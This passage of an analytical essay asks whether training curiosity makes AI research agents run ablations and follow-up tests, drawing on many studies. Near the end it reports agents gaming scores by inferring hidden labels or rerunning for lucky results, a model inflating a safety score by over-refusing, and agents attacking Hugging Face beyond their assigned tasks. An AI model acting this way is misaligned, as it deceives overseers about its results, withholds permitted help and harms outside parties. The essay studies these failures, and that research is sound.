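This is the best evidence so far for the bonus position. The penalty applied only during training, yet the agent trained with it still looked in more places and wasted fewer actions afterwards. The habit was as strong in new scenes as in familiar ones. A training signal can evidently give a language model a lasting tendency to gather information that nobody specifically requests.

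The habit also helped the agent succeed. After 300 training steps, it completed 94.0 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with a published 86.7 per cent for GiGPO, an earlier training method. The effect on repetition was much weaker in the shop, where Dupty and colleagues' agent repeated an action or an observation in 40.8 per cent of steps, compared with 43.3 per cent for the GiGPO agent.

However, the habit is a tendency to look somewhere new, and the games reward it because the missing object is usually somewhere the agent hasn't looked. Explaining a result often requires the agent to go back to where it has already looked. Suppose the environment returned only an accuracy figure, and removing the data filter left it at exactly 74.0. The agent would receive a penalty for a repeated message, even though it had just learned that the filter was useless. It would receive the same penalty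 for a successful replication.

Real logs have the opposite problem. They contain running times and other details that change with every run, and the penalty depends on an exact match, so almost every message would count as new. Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that environments with free-form or noisy messages need a more advanced measure, and that larger models may have less of the problem their penalty addresses. They also found that when their agent failed, it typically kept exploring new states until it ran out of steps.

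### Variety in research agents

Defenders of bonuses on the model's output can accept that variety isn't curiosity and still argue that it helps research. The best evidence for this comes from *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* by Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025). They examined 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which agents win medals by matching the scores of strong human entrants. The runs used six language models and 264,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

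They measured how varied the first ideas in each run (up to five) were by calculating the entropy of the model architectures the agent planned to use. Five plans with five different architectures have an entropy of 2.32 bits, and five with the same architecture have an entropy of zero. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. But the stronger language models averaged 3.5 different architectures in their first ideas and the weaker ones 2.8, so the correlation could exist just because better models also have more varied ideas.

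Audran-Reiss and colleagues addressed that doubt in an experiment with DeepSeek R1. They took two versions of a scaffold that encouraged varied ideas and changed the prompts to ask for similar ones. They ran both versions on 22 tasks, ten times each. With the changed prompts, the agent considered at most two architectures on 70 per cent of tasks, up from 40 per cent. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one version and 8.4 in the other.

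About half of that fall came from two competitions in converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use a model called T5, couldn't get it working and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Variety therefore helped largely because agents couldn't carry out some of their ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this benefit to matter less as agents become better programmers, and think variety may then help more by widening the search for good solutions. They varied the prompts rather than training with a bonus, so the experiment supports variety in general and not any particular way of producing it.

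Amayuelas and colleagues agree that such redundancy is useful but distinguish it from curiosity, because sampling more widely hardly changes what the agent knows about the world. In the classifier project, an agent with varied ideas might try changes D, E and F and reach 75. It would then have six changes to explain instead of three and less of its budget left for ablations.

Rewarding variety would be more useful if the reward applied to explanations. Rewarding an agent for an unusual but plausible explanation might lead it to consider memorisation as a possible cause. ExTra's rule would suit this purpose if developers could check which explanations were right. The bonus would then help the agent form hypotheses, but something else would have to make it test them.

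### What the experiments could have detected

CDE, CoVo and ExTra improved scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning, and ExTra also widened the range of problems a model could solve in several attempts. A model answering a contest problem has no experiment to run, so these tests could not show whether a bonus had produced a habit of running ablations. The tests also scored final answers, and Deng and colleagues note that a model can reach the right answer without valid reasoning, though the answers they inspected by hand mostly had sound reasoning.

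Dupty and colleagues measured what an agent did without specific instructions, but their games contain no result that needs explaining. The test that Engländer and colleagues ran with planted solutions is closer to research, and it would also suit an agent trained with a bonus.

MLE-bench offers the most realistic setting, since an agent there could run an ablation at any point. Audran-Reiss and colleagues scored medals, valid submissions and the variety of plans, but did not count ablations or explanations. Amayuelas and colleagues similarly complain that benchmarks for scientific agents mostly score the final product, not whether the agent's predictions improved along the way. Researchers could still search the roughly 1.2 million attempted solutions in the 11,000 MLE-bench runs for ablations. They may find few, because the scaffolds let an agent draft, debug or improve a solution but have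 no separate step for finding out why it works.

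## Does a trained trait change what an agent does?

A model trained to be curious might describe itself as curious, ask people more searching questions, or run experiments that nobody requested. The case for character training depends on whether the model runs those experiments, but most of the evidence comes from questionnaires and conversations, which are easier to score.

### What a personality questionnaire measures

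The easiest way to check a model for a trait is to ask it about itself. Most questionnaires cover the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits that includes openness, of which curiosity is a part. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) further trained 11 versions of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, scored each version on the Big Five with a multiple-choice test, and compared the scores with its accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning. If such scores were reliable, a developer could train a model to be curious and confirm the result in minutes.

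The trouble is that some respondents agree with almost anything. Psychologists deal with this by including statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I want to know how things work" and "I rarely wonder how things work". A curious person agrees with one and disagrees with the other, while a habitual agreer accepts both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this contrast to separate the trait from the bias:

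trait = midpoint + (average on direct statements − average on reversed statements) / 2

bias = (average on direct statements + average on reversed statements) / 2 − midpoint

The following invented answers use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a midpoint of 3.

| Respondent | "I want to know how things work" | "I rarely wonder how things work" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
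| Curious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Curious, with a habit of agreeing | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |

A questionnaire that contained only the first statement would give all three respondents the top score for curiosity.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 language models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For openness, the correlation between average agreement with statements describing an open person and average agreement with statements describing a closed one was −0.73 among people and +0.73 among models. Models that agreed more with one set of statements therefore tended to agree more with the opposite set too. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of that between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every statement.

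Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, this bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but still more so than the average person. Meyer and colleagues also found that the choice of statements could change a model's apparent profile, so a developer could make a model that tends to agree look curious by leaving out the reversed statements.

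This shows only that these questionnaires are a poor way to detect traits in models, not that models lack them. A model trained on a description of a curious character might well answer both kinds of statement consistently. But its training data also includes many curious people's descriptions of themselves, so consistent answers could show only that it has learned how such people describe themselves.

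### Questions that assistants ask people

Conversations give better evidence because they show what a model does when nobody is asking about its personality. Borah and colleagues collected the questions that assistants asked in four public conversation datasets and sorted them by purpose. The examples below apply their main categories to the image classifier project.

| Purpose of the question | Counts as curious? | Example |
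|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in understanding | Yes | What else differed between the two runs? |
| Find a cause or mechanism | Yes | Why would longer training help here? |
| Open up other possibilities | Yes | What else could explain the gain? |
| Examine assumptions | Yes | What are you assuming about the test set? |
| Consider another viewpoint | Yes | How would a sceptical reviewer read this? |
| Imagine a change | Yes | What would happen with new images? |
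| Get details needed for the task | No | Which dataset should I use? |
| Clear up an ambiguity | No | What do you mean by "better"? |
| Settle the format | No | Would you like a table? |
| Keep the conversation going | No | Shall I continue? |

They put intrusive or leading questions in a separate category. GPT-5-mini sorted the questions, and human annotators agreed with 92 per cent of its judgments about whether a question was curious.

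Curious questions were a minority in every dataset, but a larger one than the headline share of 17 to 28 per cent suggests. In the detailed counts, they made up 17 to 26 per cent of everything that looked like a question, but many of those apparent questions were lines of dialogue in stories, quiz items and the like. Without them, the share rises to between 21 and 39 per cent, depending on the dataset.

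Context made a large difference. In WildChat, one of the four datasets, about 61 per cent of the questions that followed an academic or research prompt were curious. The share of curious questions also varied by model, from 54 per cent for GPT-4 to 20 per cent for a small Llama 2 model, although the models had different users and topics. These figures are mildly encouraging if a research setting is meant to bring out a model's curiosity, but they come from old models, and in one of the datasets people wrote the assistant's replies.

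Borah and colleagues also found that, in the three datasets with real model replies, users' next messages were 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more likely to be curious after a model asked a curious question than after it asked an ordinary one in a similar conversation. Users who were already interested may have prompted the curious questions, so this doesn't show that the questions made them curious. In a separate analysis of the next five user messages, they found no clear difference.

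### When people want to be asked

Borah and colleagues asked 50 people to compare a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question and a curious question. Participants usually preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but more often said the curious question would keep them thinking. They were most receptive to questions when the user wanted advice or was framing a creative or research project, and less receptive when the user wanted an explanation.

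Questions that examined assumptions or opened up possibilities scored highest, and questions about causes scored lowest. A developer who rewarded a model for pleasing users could therefore discourage it from asking why, which is the question a research agent most needs to pursue. However, the participants may only have disliked being asked such questions themselves. Users who feel the same way may still be very glad to have an agent that investigates why a result holds.

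The study is small, and the direct answer was always listed first, which may have biased the results toward it. A stricter measure counted a curious question as useful only if most raters agreed that it aroused curiosity, suited the situation and was not a burden. By that measure, 18 questions were useful, 39 were not, and raters were split on the other 36.

### Training a model to ask

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, came closer to testing the trait position by training a model to be more curious. They first compared questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that six language models wrote when told to write as people from those countries. The human questions varied much more in style, with a standard deviation of 0.079 compared with 0.029 for the models. The models' questions were closest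 to those of people in Western countries, although some of the human questions were machine-translated, which may have altered their style.

The study did not cover research questions, but if they became less varied in the same way, a team of curious agents might all pursue the same explanation. In the classifier project, every agent might ask about the loss function and none about near-copies in the test set.

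The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions from ordinary users, and questions from Reddit worked best. They had GPT-4o write a remark to precede each question, so that the model would learn to respond to remarks with questions. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, with adapter training, which adjusts only a small number of added weights. They then gave each version 70 open-ended remarks, telling it that it was "a CURIOUS agent" interested in cultural awareness but not telling it to ask anything.

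| Version | Replies containing a question (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, with the prompt alone | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 20 |
| Adapter training | 75 |

Training can therefore produce a habit of asking questions that the word "curious" alone does not. In one reply, though, the fully fine-tuned model only professed curiosity. Responding to a remark about football in Brazil, it wrote that, as a curious agent, it would like to understand the social rituals better, but it asked no questions. A score based on expressions of interest would have counted this reply as curious.

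In a further test, asking questions affected the model's conclusions about social situations and customs in different countries. In one version, the model wrote one or two questions and answered them before deciding. In another, the fine-tuned model wrote the questions and the original model answered them.

| Accuracy (%) | Social norms | Cultural knowledge | Everyday customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 70.5 | 64.7 | 48.5 |
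| Original model asks itself questions | 72.1 | 67.6 | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuned model asks the questions | 71.1 | 68.2 | 56.2 |

The 6.5-point gain over the model's own questions on everyday customs is the best sign that training a model to ask questions can improve its conclusions. On the other two tests, the fine-tuned model's questions made little difference or did slightly worse. The comparison with immediate answers also gives the questions an advantage, because asking itself something gives a model extra room to reason. Every answer came from what the model had already learned, so the test could not produce unexpected results as an experiment can.

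### Why a question is not an experiment

Suppose the classifier agent asks its user, "Why would longer training help here?" By the chat study's standard, a model trained on conversation can earn full credit for curiosity just by asking this question. But the user doesn't know the answer either, and if the project runs overnight, there may be nobody to reply. To find out, the agent has to work out what each explanation predicts, choose a run that would distinguish between them, use part of its budget on it and accept the result.

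Conversational training could help an agent think of better experiments. As defenders of the trait position can point out, an investigation has to start with a question, and some questions already specify most of the experiment. "Would the gain persist on new images?" is very nearly a mechanism probe. But an agent that thinks of a better experiment wouldn't necessarily run it. The agent that submitted the isopropyl ester did so after it had found the problem with it.

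Prompting can change what a model says much more easily than what it does. In a pilot study, Borah and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 80 user messages. The model asked curious questions in 1.2 per cent of its replies when told to answer directly, 52.5 per cent when told to ask if necessary, and 83.8 per cent when encouraged to ask curious questions. But when Engländer and colleagues added "Be curious" to an agent's instructions, its use of the planted solution rose by less than one percentage point.

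The two results are not strictly comparable, because the models and tasks differed and the pilot counted a behavior that was requested in its prompt. The agent also responded much better to an instruction to investigate every file. Concrete requests worked in both cases, which is a reason to doubt that a general description of curiosity will produce a specific research habit.

### Stable habits in real agent runs

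Character training could do little if models had no lasting tendencies when they worked as agents. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such tendencies in records published by other researchers. They collected 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks in software engineering, science, web use and other areas, and analysed a sample of 27,803 runs that included 80 models and 50 scaffolds.

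They measured actions and words separately. For actions, they had gpt-oss-120b label each step with behaviours such as planning, reasoning, executing or evaluating, then calculated how often each behaviour occurred, when it occurred and what followed it. For words, they used an established program that counts words in categories such as politeness, certainty and curiosity. They statistically adjusted the resulting 318 features for the effects of the task and the scaffold.

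A feature counted as a trait if it passed three tests:

1. Stability: two random halves of a model's runs on the same task gave similar averages (a reliability of at least 0.7).
2. Consistency: the feature ranked models in a similar way on different tasks (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
3. Discrimination: differences between models accounted for at least a tenth of the remaining variation.

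Of the 318 features, 179 passed the stability test, 118 of those were also consistent, and 79 passed all three tests. Zhao and colleagues found that these 79 features formed six groups. One group describes planful agents, which keep stating what they will do next, and another describes deliberate agents, which analyse what they have just seen before acting. The other four groups, which they call talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist, describe an agent's wording. When they repeated the analysis with each kind of task left out in turn, the planful and deliberate groups reappeared every time with almost the same features.

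This supports the trait position, because it shows that models have habits of action that carry over from one kind of task to another, and a habit of investigating could in principle be one of them. But Zhao and colleagues compared existing models, which differ in size, data and every stage of training, so their results don't show that training a character can instill a chosen habit.

### Curious words and missing checks

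Curiosity is one of the 79 features, but only as a category of words. Some models consistently used more of these words than others, whatever the task. The feature belonged most strongly to the energetic group, along with phrases such as "let me check" and "I need to look at". Energetic wording had no significant relationship with success at the task. It was less common in newer models, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the least energetic. A developer who judged curiosity by wording would conclude that it had declined, whether or not the newer models investigated less.

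Ríos-García and colleagues' study of untested claims also includes three of the models, though with a different version of GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most energetic, followed by GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, and the models ranked in the same order on revising their beliefs after contrary evidence. However, gpt-oss-120b ran several independent tests of a hypothesis more often than GPT-4o did. The match on revised beliefs may mean nothing, since there are only three models and Claude was also the best at the tasks.

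Evaluation is the action closest to checking a result. The shares of an agent's behaviour devoted to planning and reasoning passed all three tests, but the share devoted to evaluation did not. Taken at face value, this suggests that how much an agent checks depends more on the situation than on the model, which would weaken the case for training a curiosity trait.

The labels are too unreliable to support that conclusion. Zhao and colleagues compared them with one person's labels on 56 steps. Overall agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement on the evaluation category was slightly below 0. If the annotator could not recognise a check, the analysis could not have found a stable tendency to check. The categories are also too broad for this question, because an ablation would probably count as executing, like any other run.

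In the same study, differences between models accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in how much agents reasoned during the first third of a run, but only 11 per cent during the last third. For planning, the figure fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Perhaps a model's habits matter less as the details of the task come to matter more, or perhaps the end of a run is simply more varied. If habits do fade, that would be a problem for research agents, because the time to ask why a result holds is usually late in a run, after the agent has the result.

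### The gap between self-description and behaviour

Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour with their answers to a Big Five questionnaire. A model that scores high on conscientiousness should be planful or deliberate, one that scores high on agreeableness should write in the cooperative style the researchers call responsible, and one that scores high on extraversion should use energetic wording. None of these correlations was significant. The strongest in the expected direction was 0.12, between conscientiousness and planfulness, and the correlation between extraversion and energetic wording was 0.07. In people, self-reported traits and matching behaviour typically correlate at about 0.30.

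Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a gap between models' knowledge of a trait and their behaviour. The work on response bias suggests a simpler explanation for part of this gap. If questionnaire scores mostly measure a habit of agreeing, they could not predict behaviour even in a model with a perfectly consistent character. Either way, a model's claim to be curious is almost no evidence of how it will work. None of the six groups corresponds to openness, the trait that includes curiosity, so there is no direct result for it.

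### Personas in new settings

A developer would also need to know whether a trait measured in one setting carries over to others. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, using personas created by prompts. They changed one detail of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much this changed the model's log-odds between two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's.

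For example, suppose A is "run another test" and B is "submit the report". An agent with an incurious persona chooses A half the time, which is a log-odds of 0. If a curious persona raises the log-odds to 1, the agent chooses A 73 per cent of the time. If further training doubles the persona's effect, the log-odds rise to 2 and the agent chooses A 88 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this multiplier, here 2, a gain. They estimated gains for 57 personal attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each pair being a model before and after a stage of training. They then used the gains to predict answers to new questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments.

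Training affected some persona attributes differently from others. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effects of most attributes but weakened those of gender. In six of the seven pairs, a separate gain for each attribute and type of task predicted the new answers slightly better than a single gain. The evidence was strongest in OLMo-3, where the typical error fell from 1.05 to 1.01 units of log-odds.

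The pattern of gains from one model was of little use for another. When Zhou and colleagues borrowed a pattern and adjusted only its overall strength, it predicted worse than a single gain in 40 of 42 cases, significantly so in 29. When they reworded the prompt but kept the same pair, new estimates outperformed the old ones in all six pairs they tested. But a pattern often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt changed, or when the persona came from a different country.

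A result about curiosity from one model or prompt is therefore weak evidence about another. A research scaffold is a bigger change than the rewording in this study because it replaces nearly everything around the model, including the instructions, the tools and the format of its replies. A developer would have to measure the trait again in the scaffold and after each major update to the model.

Zhou and colleagues did not test a trained character, and their task was a single choice between two answers rather than weeks of work. A trained trait may well carry over to new situations better than a prompted one, but Maiya and colleagues' evidence for this also comes from short exchanges.

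### The experiment that nobody has reported

No published experiment appears to have trained or steered a model towards curiosity and then counted how many ablations or follow-up tests it ran, or how often it revised its conclusions. The central claim of the trait position is therefore untested. There is evidence that training can change how often a model asks questions, and separate evidence that models have stable habits when they act as agents, but nobody has shown that training a model to ask more questions changes those habits.

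Engländer and colleagues made the closest attempt, and their unsuccessful fine-tuning is not encouraging. It shows that a model can train on examples of inquiry without becoming more inquiring, even when the test is as simple as opening a file. But they trained behaviour directly rather than a character, and they counted uses of planted solutions, not ablations, so training a curious character might still work.

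## When unprompted investigation is worth its cost

An agent that investigated everything it couldn't explain would be a poor researcher. Ablations take computing time that other work could use, and the results of many don't affect any later work. Whether an agent should run one unasked depends partly on how much work the answer is likely to save.

### What an ablation saves

Suppose a colleague wants to build the classifier's new loss function (change C) into a much larger program. The work will take 200 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one graphics processor, and an ablation of C takes 8. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the ablation will stop the colleague from starting a useless project, it saves an average of 0.20 × 200 = 40 GPU-hours, five times its cost. If the chance is only 2 per cent, it saves 4 and is not worth running. In general:

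net value = p × L − c

The ablation is worth running if p, the chance that it averts the mistake, is above c/L, where c is the cost of the ablation and L is the cost of the mistake. Here c is 8 and L is 200, so p must be above 4 per cent.

The same calculation shows when to stop. Suppose the plan has a 25 per cent chance of being a mistake, and each run of the ablation detects a mistake 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other runs, and never raises a false alarm. The first run has a 0.25 × 0.80 = 20 per cent chance of averting the mistake. Each run that finds nothing wrong makes the next one less valuable.

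| Run of the ablation | Chance of averting the mistake (%) | Expected saving (GPU-hours) | Net value (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 40 | +32 |
| Second, if the first found nothing | 5 | 10 | +2 |
| Third, if the second found nothing | 1.1 | 2.1 | −5.9 |

L is often the hardest number to estimate because it depends on who will use the result. If ten teams were about to make the same mistake, even a 2 per cent chance of stopping them all would save 40 GPU-hours on average. An agent should therefore investigate a result more thoroughly if it will be published than if one person will use it once, but the agent may not know how the result will be used.

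Few studies measure what an agent's experiments are worth in this sense. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models choose between two ways of limiting a simulated market crash, with or without the chance to experiment on a copy of the market first. The simulator then ran both choices, so the researchers knew the exact loss from each wrong decision. For the one model with complete results, experiments cut the average loss across 24 markets from 8.9 to 3.8 units. The 95 per cent interval for that reduction is wide, from 1.0 to 9.5, and the reduction does not account for the cost of the experiments.

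### Where each position would stop

A novelty bonus has no such stopping rule. The run without C earns the same bonus whether it has a 20 per cent or a 2 per cent chance of averting a mistake, and even if the colleague has already cancelled the project. Changing the weight of the bonus doesn't help, because it makes both runs more attractive or both less attractive. The bonus shrinks only as runs become familiar, and a prediction-error bonus may never shrink if the agent is watching noise.

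Bonuses for learning progress and information gain do run out, but they measure how much the agent learns, not how much depends on what it learns. An ablation that identifies one of three possible causes removes the same amount of uncertainty whether the colleague's project would use 200 GPU-hours or 2. Developers could subtract the compute used by each run from the reward, but the agent would still have no measure of the consequences of a mistake.

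A character trait leaves the agent to judge which questions are worth investigating, and the people who rated curious questions found only some of them useful. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested this judgement with a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent knows the odds for each box, and every box it checks before choosing reduces the prize. If each check reduces the prize by a tenth, the best policy is to check the likeliest box until one has a probability above 90 per cent, then choose that box.

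A small reasoning model could follow this policy. In more realistic tasks, agents had to judge the odds themselves and balanced cost against uncertainty poorly, even after reinforcement learning. They did better when given estimated odds. On factual questions, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618, and a statistical correction reduced it to 0.029. An agent may therefore be able to calculate the value of an ablation but use a badly wrong p.

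Agents can also fail to act on a correct judgement. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that had silently stopped returning anything relevant. The agents called 97 to 100 per cent of its results useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7 per cent of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions when the researchers forced it to answer at that point, but it answered only one of them when left alone.

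Writing a stopping rule or a price per search into the prompt worked only partly. When the surrounding program enforced the rule, every model succeeded more often with the broken tool. These agents were looking for facts, not running ablations, but they searched for too long, which is the opposite of the early stopping seen in research projects. Making an agent more curious might correct early stopping but worsen excessive searching.

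The author of a checklist decides in advance how much investigation it requires. The rule "ablate every change" would make an agent with forty changes use 320 GPU-hours, even if little depended on most of them. A better rule might require ablations only for changes that somebody plans to reuse, but its author would have to anticipate which projects need more.

Agents that predict, test and update come closest to the full calculation because they already assign a probability to each result, but they would also need to predict what the user would do after each one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a similar approach to testing language models, in which the tester stops collecting data where the estimates are precise enough and collects more where they are still uncertain.

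### Progress on a score without curiosity training

The strongest evidence that explanations may be unnecessary comes from two studies published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2026, in which agents worked on problems with a measurable score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

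Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents had an advantage because they could invent new methods and submit as many attempts as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had in effect been used to choose between methods.

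The agents did investigate, however, even though Wen and colleagues prescribed no workflow. They report that the agents usually ran extensive ablations and removed most of the components that had no effect, but they give no counts. This is still the clearest report of agents running ablations on their own initiative, and it fits the exception noted at the outset, where understanding leads to a higher score in the same task. The study therefore suggests that agents may need no special training in curiosity when ablations help them score higher. It does not suggest that ablations are unnecessary.

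Agents that followed a rigid checklist did worse than agents with no fixed sequence of steps, because the checklist rushed them into full experiments before they had run a small test of the underlying idea. This observation comes from development logs, not a full-scale comparison.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They had up to 48 hours per problem to find a method for retraining a small model, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training. The score combined three to five public benchmarks so that a method had to improve all of them, and methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

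On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

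Before each training run, these agents had to write a short paper describing the method and why it should work. They could not change the paper after seeing the result, so it did not include an explanation of why the method actually worked.

Chen and colleagues ran the ablations themselves, rather than the agents. For sycophancy, they reran the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, on any data they liked, the best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. This rose to 18.7 per cent when they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a version of itself, and it was 26.4 per cent without restrictions. The training objective therefore mattered far more than the data. That finding is useful to anyone who wants to build on the methods, but the agents did not need to discover it to get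 their score.

### When the score is a poor guide

A reliable score makes an ablation less valuable because the score exposes a method that doesn't work before anyone builds on it, which makes p in the formula small. Both studies also show how p can rise again.

Wen and colleagues moved two of the agents' methods from chat replies to mathematics and code. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there. They also used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system to test a method that had scored 0.78 on a chat dataset. The gain was half a point, which could have been noise, and they attribute the poor result to a weak signal from the base model. Someone who knew what each method depended on could have anticipated these failures. Running the method on code also revealed the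 failure there, so a further test can replace an explanation when the test costs little, but not when the next setting is an expensive training run or a product already in use.

Chen and colleagues produced a starker failure by giving one team of agents a single benchmark to improve. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, which measures resistance to instructions hidden in data. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the figures were −11.9 and 2.0 per cent. The agents had fixed something specific to the first benchmark, which they could not have detected from their score on it.

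A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had agents improve a larger model on ten kinds of safety problem at once. They rejected the highest-scoring version, which reached 48.0, because it refused too much. The best acceptable version scored 21.6. They had foreseen this shortcut and added a check for it, without which only somebody who asked why the score had risen would have found the problem.

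Requiring novelty did not reliably fix the problem. In two more runs, agents could test only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the resulting method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Agents in both studies also gamed their scores. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden labels from their scores, and others kept whichever random starting value scored best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

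METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, met a similar problem when it estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if runs that exploited the test count as failures. If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The estimate therefore means little until somebody has found out how the model passed.

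### Authorised scope

An experiment can be worth its cost even when the agent doesn't have permission to run it. To check for near-copies of training images, the classifier agent has to look at the test set, which its developers may have hidden so that it can't tune the program to that set. It might also need a colleague's private logs, or computing time that the user had set aside for something else. The formula ignores these restrictions unless somebody adds them to the cost, and a user is entitled to refuse even a worthwhile experiment.

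Amayuelas and colleagues want agents' curiosity to stay aligned with human interests, but none of their five requirements limits what an agent may do to learn. Developers could add a limit by having the agent discard unauthorised experiments before ranking the rest. A checklist sets the tightest limit, provided the agent runs only what is on it. Developers using an exploration bonus could penalise unauthorised experiments during training, but the agent would later work on projects with different permissions.

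A description of a curious character could include respect for limits, but an agent may recognise a limit and still ignore it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked, and that they took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Understanding the scorer could also have helped them pass, so the finding doesn't prove that they were curious.

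Developers can enforce some limits without relying on the agent's character. Chen and colleagues kept their hidden benchmark under a separate user account that the agents' software had no permission to read. An agent blocked this way can still tell the user that near-copies in the test set might explain the gain and ask for permission to check. Asking takes almost no effort and leaves the decision with the user.
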